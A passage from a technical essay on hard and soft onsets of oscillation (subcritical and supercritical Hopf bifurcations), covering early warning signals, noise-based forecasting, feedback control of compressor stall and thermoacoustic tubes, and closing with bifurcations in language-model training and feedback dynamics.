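Fast sweeps also make a hard onset more dangerous. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, found that the faster they raised the voltage of a heater in a tube, the further past the Hopf point the hum began. The oscillation is then larger when it appears and takes longer to bring back down. Bonciolini and colleagues simulated a controller that lowers the parameter as soon as the oscillation reaches a danger level. When the parameter had been rising five times as fast, the oscillation stayed above that level twice as long and released nine times as much energy.

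Pavithran, Midhun and Sujith (2022), in *Tipping in complex systems under fast variations of parameters*, increased the air flow through another combustor, raising the Reynolds number from 13,000 to about 21,500. The combustor never began to oscillate strongly when the increase took 200 seconds, but it developed oscillations of about 8,000 Pa when the increase took 80 seconds. Once the Reynolds number rose faster than a critical rate of about 60 per second, faster increases started the oscillation at lower Reynolds numbers.

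The cause was a second parameter that the experimenters did not control. The combustor's walls warmed up during each run, and they found that warmer walls damped the sound more strongly. The damping could keep pace with the growing energy input from the flame only during a slow increase. The same might be true of the heated tube in the shock experiment, which reached 2.16 V after 12 minutes of warming in the quiet trials but almost at once in the loud ones. Repeating the sudden step in a preheated tube would test this. For engines, Pavithran and colleagues recommend testing at the fastest throttle change expected in use, because a slow test can miss the oscillation.

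## Can the kind of onset be predicted?

With a reliable model of a system, one can predict the kind of onset by calculating the first Lyapunov coefficient from the model's equations. Often there is no such model, and collecting data past the Hopf point may be dangerous. Measurements made before oscillations begin can still indicate that a threshold is near, because the growth rate μ approaches zero. They give much less information about the kind of onset, which depends on the cubic coefficient a, because a hardly affects small motions.

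### Critical slowing down

Below the Hopf point, a small disturbance shrinks as e^(μt), with μ negative. It halves in about 3.5 units of time at μ = −0.2 and in about 35 at μ = −0.02. This increase in recovery time, known as critical slowing down, occurs before both soft and hard onsets because it depends only on the linear terms.

Background noise makes it possible to detect the slowing without disturbing the system on purpose. When recovery is slow, the effects of many small kicks from the noise add up, so the variance of the signal rises. In the linear equation the mean squared amplitude is 2D/|μ|, where D is the noise strength, so it doubles when the distance to the Hopf point halves. Each kick also affects more of the later readings, an effect usually measured by the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the next.

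How fast these measures rise depends on the noise as well as on μ. *Impact of spinning on the early-warning signs in non-Markovian stochastic systems* (2026) simulates a Hopf bifurcation driven by noise that is correlated in time. Far from the threshold, the strength of that correlation determined how steeply the warning signs rose. Near the threshold, the nonlinear terms flattened the rise. Extrapolating the rise to estimate the threshold can therefore give the wrong answer if the assumed noise is wrong.

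### Warnings from a heated tube

Gopalakrishnan, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Early warning signals for critical transitions in a thermoacoustic system*, looked for these signs in a heated tube with a hard onset. They raised the heating power from 330 W in steps of 2 W every 20 seconds until the hum began to grow at 394 W. The variance rose well before the hum began to grow, but the autocorrelation fell, although theory predicts a rise. When they used loudspeakers to play noise ten times as strong as the background, both measures rose.

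They concluded that variance is the more robust warning. However, they already knew when the onset occurred and ended the record just before it. The test shows that the variance trended upward, but not that an operator watching it would have known when to stop.

In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith found the opposite ranking of the two measures. They raised the heater voltage steadily, at rates of up to 240 millivolts a second, and calculated each measure over one-second windows. The autocorrelation rose well before the hum, whereas the variance rose steeply only as the hum grew. They also found that the variance was proportional to 1/(1 − autocorrelation).

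This relation suggests that both measures reflected the same change. The readings were 0.1 milliseconds apart, so the tone barely changed from one to the next and its autocorrelation was close to 1, while the noise had an autocorrelation of 0. If the signal consists of a strengthening tone and measurement noise of constant variance N, the autocorrelation of the whole signal is the tone's share of the variance, and the total variance is N/(1 − autocorrelation). At the alarm level of 0.4 that Pavithran and Sujith chose, the variance would already be 67% above that of the noise alone. This increase is easy to miss on a graph scaled to include the hum. The practical advantage of autocorrelation may simply be its fixed upper limit of 1, which makes an alarm level easier to choose.

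Faster sweeps shortened the warning time, measured from the alarm to the steepest growth of the sound. This time was proportional to the sweep rate to the power −0.76, so doubling the rate cut it by about 41%, and a tenfold increase cut it by 83%. The Hurst exponent, a measure of irregularity that falls towards zero as a regular tone emerges, gave a similar power of −0.84. Because fast sweeps delay the hum until well past the Hopf point, an alarm can come before the hum but after the rest state has lost stability.

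Pavithran and Sujith also checked for false alarms by holding the heater at 254 W and found none, but this was an easy test because the Hopf point was at about 600 W.

Critical slowing down also does not reveal the fold point. In r′ = μr + r³ − r⁵, small disturbances decay at a rate of 0.25 at the fold point and only slightly faster or slower on either side, so their decay does not show that a large oscillation has become possible. In one example from Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' tube, a sudden disturbance started the hum without warning.

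### Recognising a Hopf bifurcation

A rising variance does not even show that the threshold is a Hopf point, since it could be a fold of steady states. Hobden and colleagues try to tell the two apart with vector autoregression, which uses simultaneous records of several variables. The method finds the matrix that best predicts the next set of readings from the current one. The logarithm of this matrix, divided by the time between readings, estimates the Jacobian. If a single real eigenvalue approaches zero, the system is probably nearing a fold, and if a complex pair approaches the imaginary axis, it is nearing a Hopf point.

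Tests of the method used simulated data from known equations, including the fifth-degree equation with a hard onset. As the parameter drifted towards the Hopf point, the estimated real part of the eigenvalues rose towards zero. Early in the run, the fit gave two separate real eigenvalues instead of the complex pair. Ordinary autocorrelation gave an equally clear warning in this case.

Vector autoregression was more useful for a system with one variable a hundred times faster than the other. For much of the approach to the bifurcation, the autocorrelation and the eigenvalue nearest zero both changed as if the system were becoming more stable. The other eigenvalue was moving steadily towards zero and was the better warning sign.

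Vector autoregression estimates only the linear terms, so it cannot distinguish soft from hard onsets. Hobden and colleagues knew that their Hopf bifurcation was subcritical only because they had chosen the equations.

In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to classify records by the bifurcation they lead to: a fold, a transcritical bifurcation (in which two steady states exchange stability), a Hopf bifurcation or none. The network can therefore predict that an oscillation is coming, but not whether it will start small or large, because it has only one Hopf category. One could train a network with separate supercritical and subcritical categories, but it would have to detect the effect of the cubic term in data from before the oscillation starts.

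### How noise reveals the cubic term

The cubic term makes the decay rate of a disturbance depend on its size. At μ = −0.1, an oscillation of amplitude 0.2 decays at a rate of 0.14 if a = −1 and about 0.06 if a = +1. The onset will therefore be soft if large disturbances die out faster than small ones, and hard if they die out more slowly. At amplitude 0.02, however, the two rates are 0.1004 and 0.0996, too close to distinguish in most experiments.

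Lee (2020), in *System Identification near a Hopf Bifurcation via the Noise-Induced Dynamics*, describes a method by Lim and Epureanu (2011) that predicts both the kind of onset and the later amplitude from the system's recovery from large disturbances. The method requires knowing in advance where the Hopf point is.

Noise can replace the deliberate disturbances, since it produces oscillations of many sizes. Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for the long-run probability P of an amplitude r gives

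ln(P/r) = constant + (μr²/2 + ar⁴/4 − br⁶/6)/D.

Plotting the left-hand side against r² gives a straight, downward-sloping line for a linear system. With a soft onset, the line bends downwards, because large oscillations die out faster and are rarer than the linear equation predicts. With a hard onset, it initially bends upwards, because large oscillations last longer and are more common. The direction of the bend gives the sign of a, even if D is unknown.

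Strong noise can make the difference visible in P itself. At μ = −0.26, just below the fold point, rest is the only stable state of the equation with a = b = 1. With D = 0.01, P has one peak at an amplitude of 0.22 and another at 0.76, close to the size of the large oscillation that appears when μ reaches the fold point. The second peak is only about 8% higher than the dip between them, so fitting the whole curve is safer than counting peaks. For the soft equation r′ = μr − r³, P has a single peak at every noise level.

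The kind of onset also affects how the frequency spectrum changes with noise strength. Noise produces a peak near the system's natural frequency, and the peak is narrower when oscillations decay more slowly. In the example at μ = −0.26, the decay rate is 0.26 for tiny oscillations, 0.01 at amplitude 0.71 and 0.26 again at amplitude 1. As the noise gets stronger, the response should therefore become more regular at first and then less regular, an effect called coherence resonance. With a soft onset, larger oscillations always decay faster, so stronger noise only widens the peak.

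Lee reports that Ushakov and colleagues showed in 2005 that the response to noise can distinguish the two kinds of Hopf bifurcation. Kabiraj and colleagues (2015) observed coherence resonance in a combustor below its bistable range. Using this effect to judge how far away the threshold is requires an alarm level chosen from earlier experience.

### Shaking a jet and a flame

Lee, working with Vikrant Gupta, Larry Li and others, turned the response to noise into a forecast of the whole onset. The method has five steps:

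1. Set the control parameter to several values below the bistable range. At each one, play random noise through a loudspeaker at many volumes and record how often each amplitude occurs.
2. Use the size and width of the spectral peak to work out the noise strength D for each loudspeaker voltage.
3. Fit the formula for ln(P/r) to the measurements, adding higher powers of r until the data can no longer determine another coefficient.
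4. Plot the coefficients against the control parameter and extend them past the measured range, with a straight line for the linear coefficient and a power law for the others.
5. Solve the amplitude equation without noise, using the extended coefficients, to find the Hopf point, any fold point and the amplitude of the oscillation.

Lee applied this to a flame inside an upright tube, with the flame's position as the control parameter, and to a jet of helium and air entering still air. The jet starts to oscillate as its Reynolds number rises. The onset was hard for one mixture of the gases and apparently soft for another. The third system was a turbulent combustor of adjustable length, which needed no loudspeaker because the turbulence supplied the noise.

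| System | Predicted by Lee | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Flame tube (flame position as a fraction of tube length) | soft, Hopf point 0.269 | soft, between 0.267 and 0.273 |
| First jet (Reynolds number) | hard, Hopf point 790, fold point 758 | hard, 787 and 757 |
| Second jet (Reynolds number) | hard, Hopf point 606, fold point 588 | no hysteresis, Hopf point 592 |
| Turbulent combustor (length) | soft, Hopf point 1,523 mm | soft, about 1,500 to 1,550 mm |

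The forecast for the first jet is the most impressive result. Lee used only data from Reynolds numbers up to about 755, before the jet entered its bistable range, and predicted both thresholds to within 0.5%. The model also reproduced the size and shape of the oscillation at a Reynolds number of 806.

The second jet shows that the kind of onset can remain uncertain even when measurements come very close to the Hopf point. The last measurement was at a Reynolds number of 590, only 2 below the observed Hopf point, yet the model predicted a hard onset and the experiment had found no hysteresis. Lee notes that the measured amplitude does jump at onset, and suggests that the jet has a bistable range too narrow to see. Background noise narrows this range, and including that effect moves the predicted onset to 592, the observed value.

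That explanation is plausible, but it depends heavily on the noise. Without noise, the predicted bistable range is 18 wide, more than half as wide as in the first jet. The fit may also be a source of error. When Lee added two more nonlinear terms, the cubic coefficient stayed positive but became roughly three to twenty times as large, depending on the jet and the Reynolds number. A sweep of the second jet with finer steps and less background noise could show whether the model or the original label was wrong.

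In the flame tube, P had a single peak at every noise level just before the onset, as expected for a soft onset. The amplitude forecast was less accurate than the forecast of the Hopf point. Just past the onset, the model predicted a louder sound than Lee measured. Further on, the prediction matched the measurements only after Lee filtered out the overtones, probably because the tube passes energy from its main tone to its overtones and the model has only one tone.

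For the combustor, Lee estimated the coefficients from how the oscillation tended to grow or shrink over short times at each amplitude. The predicted amplitudes were reasonable and improved when Lee included the turbulence. But Lee needed data from the oscillating combustor to find the turbulence strength past the onset, so the improved predictions were not true forecasts.

The method therefore gave the observed kind of onset in three of four cases, with only one clearly hard onset among them. For the jets, Lee also used measurements from an earlier thesis, which included their behaviour past the onset. A stricter test would be to publish the forecast before crossing the threshold.

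### What a quiet record can miss

The cubic term affects a noisy system more when the noise is stronger or the Hopf point is closer. When the effect is small, it changes the mean squared amplitude by a fraction of about 4aD/μ². With D = 0.0001 and a = ±1, the size of the change is 1% at μ = −0.2, 4% at μ = −0.1 and 25% at μ = −0.04. A change of 1% is hard to detect, especially when D and μ are uncertain.

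With a hard onset, the conditions that make the cubic term easier to detect also make an early jump more likely. The barrier that keeps the system at rest has a height ΔV of about μ²/(4a), so the cubic term's fractional effect, 4aD/μ², is the noise strength D divided by the barrier height. As this effect rises from 10% to 25%, the factor e^(ΔV/D) that governs the waiting time for a jump falls from about 22,000 to about 55.

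*Early warning of critical transitions* (2026) finds the same conflict by fitting a simple nonlinear model to simulated records. The fit distinguished the two kinds of bifurcation more reliably with stronger noise and closer to the transition, conditions that also make an early jump more likely. Longer records helped too, but they give the system more time to jump. The paper's examples are pitchfork bifurcations, which have the same cubic term.

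Lee's method avoids much of this risk by driving the system with noise below the fold point, where even a large oscillation dies out once the noise stops. In an unfamiliar system, though, the fold point is unknown. One precaution is to start far from the suspected threshold and switch off the noise regularly. If the oscillation continues, the system is already in its bistable range. This test is reasonable for a small jet, but not for a machine that a single large oscillation could damage.

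The fitted equation, which assumes that one oscillation dominates, becomes less reliable further from the threshold. The extrapolation also assumes that the coefficients keep following simple curves. In the combustor, the linear coefficient rose in a straight line over only part of the range, so Lee had to restrict the fit to that part.

A system's record may contain no evidence of a distant state. For example, two systems could have identical equations up to an amplitude of 0.5, with only one having another stable oscillation at amplitude 2. If the noise never carries either system beyond 0.5, their records have the same statistics, so no fitting method or neural network can distinguish them.

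A correct forecast of a soft onset can therefore still be falsely reassuring. In the earlier example of a soft onset followed by a jump, r′ = r(μ − r² + 3r⁴ − (8/3)r⁶), the term that causes the jump, 3r⁴, is only 3% as large as r² at amplitude 0.1. A fit to quiet data would probably miss this term. It would then correctly predict the small oscillation that starts at μ = 0 but not the later jump.

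## How can a hard onset be reversed or softened?

An operator can stop an oscillation by lowering the control parameter past the fold point, by pushing the state back below the threshold amplitude, or by changing the system so that the bistable range disappears.

### Three ways back to rest

Lowering the parameter requires the least knowledge. The operator can lower it until the oscillation stops, without knowing the fold point, and then raise it again to any value below the Hopf point. An operator who does know the fold point can plan how far to lower the parameter. For the heated tube at 100 litres of air a minute, the heater power had to come down by 7%. The method fails if the parameter can't be lowered to the fold point, as with a bridge fluttering in the wind, where nobody can control the wind speed.

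Pushing the state can stop the oscillation without changing the parameter, as with the pulse that silenced the squid axon. This works only in the bistable range, because past the Hopf point there is no stable rest state to return to. The operator needs to know the threshold amplitude and the phase of the oscillation.

Suppose a push instantly shifts the state a certain distance in a fixed direction. In the equation r′ = μr + r³ − r⁵ at μ = −0.1, the state circles at a distance of 0.94 from rest, and the push must bring it within 0.34 of rest to stop the oscillation. Even a push of the best size works during only about 12% of the cycle. This share is 21% at μ = −0.2 and 3% at μ = −0.01, so the oscillation gets harder to stop closer to the Hopf point. A later disturbance can also restart the oscillation.

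Changing the system requires the most knowledge, because the operator needs to know how the change affects the growth rate of tiny oscillations and how that rate varies with amplitude. But the system can then run in its former bistable range without the risk of another jump.

### Moving the threshold or changing the kind

Bifurcation control means designing a control input that changes where or how a bifurcation happens. Chen, Moiola and Wang (2000) review its methods in *Bifurcation Control*. Many of these methods use feedback, in which a sensor measures the state and an actuator responds to it.

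Linear feedback adds a term −cr to the amplitude equation:

r′ = (μ − c)r + r³ − r⁵.

The Hopf point moves from 0 to c and the fold point from −0.25 to c − 0.25. The loop keeps its width and the jump keeps its size, but both occur at higher values of μ.

Preventing an oscillation therefore takes less control than stopping one. At μ = 0.05, c above 0.05 makes the rest state stable. But if the large oscillation is already running, c = 0.1 only reduces its amplitude from 1.02 to 0.97, because the system is in its bistable range. Stopping it takes c above 0.30, which moves the fold point past the operating setting.

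Nonlinear feedback can instead add a term −kr³:

r′ = μr + (1 − k)r³ − r⁵.

The growth rate of a tiny oscillation is still μ, so the Hopf point stays at μ = 0. The cubic coefficient, which has the same sign as the first Lyapunov coefficient, falls from 1 to 1 − k. The earlier fold formula then gives the hysteresis loop a width of (1 − k)²/4, so the loop closes at k = 1.

| k | Jump at μ = 0 | Fold point | Settled amplitude at μ = 0.01 |
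|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.0625 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | −0.0025 | 0.40 |
| 1 | none | none | 0.32 |
| 2 | none | none | 0.10 |

For k above 1, the onset is soft. The operator does not need to know the original coefficient exactly. If the coefficient is between 0.5 and 1.5, k = 2 is enough.

A softened system still oscillates past the Hopf point. For small μ, its amplitude is about √(μ/(k − 1)), so halving the amplitude requires quadrupling k − 1, and no finite k brings it to zero. If even a small oscillation is unacceptable, the operator has to move the threshold as well.

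In the oscillator x″ − (μ + x² − x⁴)x′ + x = 0, an actuator could soften the onset by applying a force −κx²x′. This reduces the coefficient of x² from 1 to 1 − κ, so the hysteresis loop disappears at κ = 1. Near rest the force is much smaller than ordinary linear friction, so it does not move the Hopf point.

The general theory comes from Abed and Fu (1986), in *Local Feedback Stabilization and Bifurcation Control, I. Hopf Bifurcation*. Feedback that makes the rest state stable exactly at the Hopf point turns a dangerous boundary, in Bautin's sense, into a safe one with a soft onset. Abed and Fu showed that such feedback exists for typical systems and how to calculate it from a series expansion of the system's equations.

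Feedback cannot always soften a hard onset. In *Feedback Stabilization of Steady-State and Hopf Bifurcations*, Wang and Murray (1998) studied systems in which the actuator has no linear effect on the critical oscillation. They found conditions under which no sufficiently smooth feedback can make the onset soft while keeping the rest of the system stable.

Where linear feedback works, it may be the better choice. Chen and colleagues describe a model of a generator that supplies a motor and other loads. As the demand for reactive power rises, the steady state loses stability in a subcritical Hopf bifurcation at 10.946 (in the model's units), then disappears at 11.410, where the voltage collapses. Feedback proportional to the cube of the generator's speed deviation makes the Hopf bifurcation soft, so the system can run with stable oscillations close to the point of collapse. Feedback proportional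 to the deviation itself eliminates the Hopf bifurcation, so the system can stay at its steady state up to that point. Both controls are zero at the steady state, so neither shifts it.

### Compressor stall

An axial compressor drives air into a jet engine through rows of rotating blades. Closing the throttle raises the pressure, but near the maximum pressure the compressor can enter rotating stall, in which a patch of slow-moving air forms and travels round the compressor more slowly than the rotor. A sensor at a fixed point registers an oscillation as the patch passes. The standard model, by Moore and Greitzer, tracks only the size of the disturbance, so stall begins at a pitchfork bifurcation in the model.

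The bifurcation is subcritical, so the compressor jumps to fully developed stall, and returning the throttle to its earlier position may not end the stall. According to Chen and colleagues, engines therefore run well below the maximum pressure, which reduces performance.

*Active control of compressor stall inception* (Liaw and Abed, 1996) analysed throttle control in this model. It found that linear feedback has no effect on the critical disturbance at the onset of stall, because the throttle acts evenly on the air all round the compressor, whereas stall is uneven. Liaw and Abed therefore added feedback proportional to the square of the stall amplitude A. This feedback opens the throttle, which increases the air flow and lowers the growth rate of stall by an amount proportional to A². The amplitude equation gains a term −kA³, which removes the jump and the hysteresis in the model.

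A linear controller can have the same effect if it responds to a quantity that varies as A², the square of the disturbance's amplitude. *Rotating stall control via bifurcation stabilization* (1998) proposes controlling the throttle with feedback from the pressure rise, and finds that linear feedback is enough to eliminate the hysteresis loop. In the Moore–Greitzer model, a small stall disturbance changes the average pressure roughly in proportion to A², so linear pressure feedback adjusts the throttle in roughly the same proportion.

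Experiments on a real compressor also removed the hysteresis loop. In *Active Control of an Axial Flow Compressor via Pulsed Air Injection*, D'Andrea, Behnken and Murray used pressure sensors near the rotor to find the size and position of the stall disturbance, and timed pulses of injected air accordingly. The stall point moved only slightly. Their model explains the loop's disappearance as a change in the kind of bifurcation.

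The injected air itself may account for part of the effect. Behnken, Leung and Murray (1997), in *Characterizing the Effects of Air Injection on Compressor Performance*, injected air without feedback and found drastic changes in the stall point and the size of the hysteresis loop. Comparing pulsed injection with steady injection of the same average amount of air would show how much the feedback contributes.

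Actuator speed is another difficulty. Yeung and Murray (1997), in *Reduction of Bleed Valve Bandwidth Requirements for Control of Rotating Stall*, controlled stall with a valve that lets some of the compressed air escape. On a compressor turning 100 times a second, the valve worked only with steady air injection. More injection reduced the required valve rate from about 145 Hz to below 10 Hz. An operator therefore needs to know the actuator's response speed as well as the sign of the cubic coefficient.

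### When the actuator reaches its limit

A control designed for small oscillations near the threshold may be too weak for large ones. Suppose the term −2r³ softens the onset but the actuator cannot exceed a strength of 0.1. The equation is then

r′ = μr + r³ − r⁵ − (2r³ or 0.1, whichever is smaller).

After a small disturbance at μ = 0.01, the system settles at an amplitude of 0.10, where the actuator uses about 2% of its strength. A slow sweep near the Hopf point would show a soft onset. But a disturbance that carries the amplitude past 0.50 grows into an oscillation of amplitude 0.94, which the actuator cannot stop. The actuator limit must be at least 0.19 to eliminate this large oscillation.

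Wang and Murray (1997), in *Effects of Noise, Magnitude Saturation, and Rate Limits on Rotating Stall Control*, found the same weakness in a compressor model. Noise in the flow and limits on how far and how fast the valve can move seriously reduced the basin of attraction of the mild stall that the control is meant to produce. Wang, Yeung and Murray, in *Bifurcation Control of Rotating Stall with Actuator Magnitude and Rate Limits*, derived formulas for how far control can extend the operating range under these limits. The formulas agreed qualitatively with experiments on a single-stage compressor.

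Testing a softened system therefore requires more than a sweep from rest. The test should also apply the largest disturbance expected in use and check whether the control can stop a large oscillation that has already started.

### Absorbers with a nonlinear spring

A vibration absorber is a small mass attached to the vibrating structure by a spring and a damper, and it needs no sensor or power supply. In *Suppression of Limit Cycle Oscillations using the Nonlinear Tuned Vibration Absorber*, Habib and Kerschen (2015) designed one whose linear spring moves the threshold and whose cubic spring keeps the onset soft. They tested the design only in calculations.

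The structure in their model is a van der Pol oscillator with a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Without an absorber, its rest state loses stability as soon as the damping at rest becomes negative. The best linear tuning moves this threshold to a damping ratio of −√ε/2, where ε is the absorber's mass as a fraction of the structure's. For ε = 0.05, the threshold is about −0.11. At that damping ratio, a tiny oscillation of the structure without an absorber would double in amplitude every cycle.

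If the absorber has only a linear spring, a small change in its tuning can determine whether the onset is hard or soft. Habib and Kerschen found a hard onset when the absorber's natural frequency was 0.970 times that of the structure, and a soft one at 0.985. Tuning the absorber to the structure's natural frequency would be a safer way to avoid a hard onset, but would lower the threshold by about 30%.

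Even with the soft onset at 0.985, the branch of oscillations folds back, so a separate large oscillation coexists with rest over a considerable part of the range where rest is stable. The first Lyapunov coefficient would not indicate this coexistence.

The cubic spring offsets the effect of the structure's own stiffening. Its strength should be ε/(1 + ε)² times that of the structure's cubic spring, in Habib and Kerschen's scaled units, or 0.0136 in this example. With this value the onset was soft at both tunings, though at one the branch still had a pair of folds. Raising the strength to 0.018 removed the dangerous bistable regions at both tunings and made the oscillations smaller. The formula is a good starting point, but the final design needs a calculation that includes large oscillations.

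An absorber with no linear spring, called a nonlinear energy sink, moves the threshold much less. Habib and Kerschen put its limit at ε/4, or 0.0125 for the same mass, about a ninth of what their design achieves. At a negative damping ratio of 0.025, the energy sink only reduced the oscillation, while their absorber stopped it. However, other researchers have tested energy sinks experimentally, so there is more practical evidence for them than for Habib and Kerschen's calculated design.

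### A pipe that returns the tube's own sound

A simple pipe can act as a passive control for the heated tube. In *Self-coupling*, Srikanth, Sahay and colleagues (2022) connected the ends of a vinyl pipe to opposite sides of a 104 cm long tube, near the tube's middle. Sound enters the pipe and returns to the tube after a delay.

The delay works best when the pipe is about as long as the tube, or three times as long. Sound takes half a cycle of the hum to travel the length of the tube, so a pipe of either length returns each pressure peak when the pressure in the tube is lowest. The pipe's position also matters, because the pressure swings are largest near the middle of the tube. With a hum of 200 Pa (all pressures here are root mean square), a pipe 95 cm long and 4 mm wide stopped the sound when attached 55% of the way along the tube, but had little effect at 82%.

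Without the pipe, at an air flow of 120 litres a minute, the hum jumped to about 290 Pa when it began. When Srikanth and colleagues lowered the power, its amplitude was still about 200 Pa just before it stopped. A pipe 8 mm wide and 1.17 times as long as the tube moved both the Hopf point and the fold point to higher powers, but the jump and the hysteresis remained. Linear feedback has the same effect in the amplitude equation, and their model of the pipe is linear in the pressure. The pipe can therefore make a given heater power safe without softening the onset.

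Quiet hums were easier to stop than loud ones. At 80 litres a minute, the pipe silenced a 120 Pa hum over a wide range of pipe lengths and widths. It silenced a 320 Pa hum only when the pipe was about one or three times as long as the tube, though wider pipes allowed more variation in length. Srikanth and colleagues produced the louder hum by raising the heater power, which also increased the energy input, so the experiment does not separate the effect of loudness from that of the stronger energy input.

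Connecting two tubes also risks spreading oscillation from one to the other. In a model of two identical tubes, Srikanth, Pawar and colleagues (2022, *Dynamical States and Bifurcations in Coupled Thermoacoustic Oscillators*) found that a connection raised the Hopf point by 22% when both tubes had the same heater power. But when one tube was oscillating and the other was quiet, the connection made the quiet tube oscillate too, even though its power was 21% below its own Hopf point.

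The single-tube model also shows why it matters when the operator opens the pipe. At some positions away from the middle, a pipe that was open from the start kept the tube quiet, but opening the same pipe after the hum had developed did not stop the hum. At those positions, the pipe made the rest state stable at the operating power but did not eliminate the large oscillation.

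## How do abrupt changes in AI models begin?

When researchers report an abrupt change in an AI model, such as harmful answers becoming common or a new skill appearing, the change usually persists rather than oscillates. The distinction between soft and hard onset in Hopf bifurcations may still apply, since it also exists in bifurcations without oscillation, such as the pitchfork. A behaviour may grow smoothly from zero past a threshold (soft onset), or a model may jump between two states that are both stable at the same setting (hard onset). To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a control parameter that can be held fixed while the system settles.

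### Finding a control parameter

Four quantities could play the part of the heater power:

- the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a language model picks the next token (a word or part of a word);
- the steering strength, which is the size of a vector that researchers add to the model's internal activations to push its output in some direction;
- the share of bad examples in the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model;
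- the number of training steps.

Temperature and steering strength work like the heater power, because the model's weights stay the same while the output settles. The share of bad examples can also be held fixed, but each value needs its own training run. Runs that all start from the same original model can reveal a threshold, but not whether a second state is stable at the same share.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats training as a dynamical system whose state is the weights. The number of training steps is therefore the system's time, not a setting. A graph of harmful answers against training steps is like a recording of the tube after someone has switched on the heater, not a sweep of the heater power.

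Even a system with a soft onset can look abrupt in such a recording. If r′ = r − r³ starts at r = 0.000001, the amplitude stays below 0.1 for 11.5 units of time, then climbs to 0.9 in about 3 more. The setting stays constant during the climb, and the system has only one stable state.

Researchers can partly get around this by saving the weights at many points in training and studying each saved model. Farid notes that the weights change slowly during training and stay fixed while a model generates text. Each saved model's output can therefore settle, but the saved models cover only the path that training happened to take.

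### Bifurcations in discrete time

Training and text generation both proceed in steps, so a map describes them better than a rate of change does. A map gives the next state from the current one, and a fixed point is a state that it leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies small deviations by numbers called multipliers, which may be complex. The deviations die out if every multiplier is smaller than 1 in size. A fixed point can lose its stability in several ways:

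- In a fold, a multiplier reaches +1, and a stable and an unstable fixed point typically meet and vanish.
- In a flip, or period doubling, a multiplier reaches −1, and deviations begin to alternate in sign.
- In a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, a complex pair of multipliers reaches size 1, and the state begins to circle the fixed point.

The Neimark–Sacker bifurcation is the discrete-time counterpart of the Hopf bifurcation. Reading the state of the heated tube once every millisecond, instead of continuously, would turn its Hopf bifurcation into a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation.

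Flips and Neimark–Sacker bifurcations can both be soft or hard. Take the map that sends x to −(1 + μ)x + cx³, which has a flip at μ = 0. With c = 1, the flip is soft. Just past it, the state settles into alternating between +√μ and −√μ, so the amplitude again follows the square-root law. With c = −1, the flip is hard. The alternating states ±√(−μ) exist only below μ = 0 and are unstable, so they mark a threshold amplitude.

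Gradient descent, the basic training method, can have a soft flip. At each step it changes a weight u by −η times the slope of the loss, where the loss measures the model's error and η is the learning rate. Near a minimum with curvature λ, the multiplier is 1 − ηλ, which reaches −1 at ηλ = 2. One of Farid's examples is the loss (u² − 1)²/4, whose minimum at u = 1 has curvature 2, so the flip occurs at η = 1. Just above η = 1, the weight alternates between two values √(1 − 1/η) apart, which is 0.10 at η = 1.01 and 0.20 at η = 1.04. As in the Hopf examples, the quadratic terms help determine whether the onset is soft or hard, and here the cubic term alone would have made it hard.

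According to Farid's survey, the curvature of a real network typically rises during training until ηλ is about 2, and ηλ then stays near that value. Farid trained a very small language model at 56 learning rates from each of three random starts. In the 144 runs that did not diverge, the median final value of ηλ was 2.14. At the lowest learning rates, the loss alternated almost perfectly from one step to the next, and at higher rates it fluctuated less regularly. Damian and colleagues explain the steady value of ηλ with a two-variable model in which a large oscillation lowers the curvature, which brings the system back to the threshold.

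Training can therefore sustain an oscillation, but this experiment does not show whether the onset is soft or hard. For each random start, the runs began from the same weights at every learning rate, so they could not reveal a second stable state. In the runs that Farid examined more closely, two to six directions were past the threshold at once, and a formula for a single weight does not cover that case.

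### A language model fed its own average output

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a language model under conditions much like those of the heated tube. A language model represents each token by a vector called its embedding. In ordinary generation, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one and adds it to the text. Jones instead averaged the embeddings of all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and fed this average back in as the next input. The prompt stayed fixed and each new average replaced the last, so the next state depended only on the current one:

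F(x) = p₁(x)e₁ + p₂(x)e₂ + …

Here x is the vector fed back, eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and pᵢ(x) is the probability of that token after the prompt and x. In the model that Jones studied most closely, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, x has 896 numbers and the sum has 151,936 terms. The control parameters were the temperature T and the steering strength α, which is the size of the added vector as a fraction of a typical activation. In a typical scan, Jones held both constant, discarded the first 300 steps and recorded the next 300.

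At some settings the system settled into a repeating cycle, and at others it moved chaotically. The cycles depend on the network between input and output. Jones proved that without this network, a kind of energy would fall at every step in a model that uses the same embeddings for input and output. Such a system cannot cycle, because it would have to return to a higher energy.

Jones found both folds and flips. At T = 0.77, a two-step cycle has "is" and "it" as its most probable tokens. As α increases to 0.0628, this cycle meets an unstable one and both vanish in a fold. Just past the fold, the state still moves slowly through the region where the cycle was. One passage took 14 rounds of the former cycle when α was 0.0001 past the fold, and another took 144 rounds when α was 0.000003 past it. At four other folds, Jones predicted the passage times from the network's derivatives before running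 the tests, and 42 of 48 predictions were correct to within one round.

The flips occur in a three-step cycle whose most probable tokens are a blank line, "The" and "existence". At T = 0.70, increasing α repeatedly doubles the length of this cycle until the motion becomes chaotic. Jones located nine flips, and the distances between successive flips shrink by a factor that approaches Feigenbaum's constant, 4.669, which many simple maps share.

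Jones classified only two flips, both at a higher temperature, by calculating their cubic coefficients, and found both to be supercritical. Close to these flips, the predicted amplitudes of the alternation were within about 0.5% of the measured ones. The nine flips in the sequence also look soft, because a stable cycle of twice the length continues beyond each one, but Jones did not calculate their coefficients and leaves them unclassified.

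The paper identifies no Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, so it contains no direct counterpart to a soft or hard Hopf bifurcation. It mentions an oscillatory instability in Huginn, a model that applies the same block of layers repeatedly, but does not identify which bifurcation causes it.

### Two cycles at one setting

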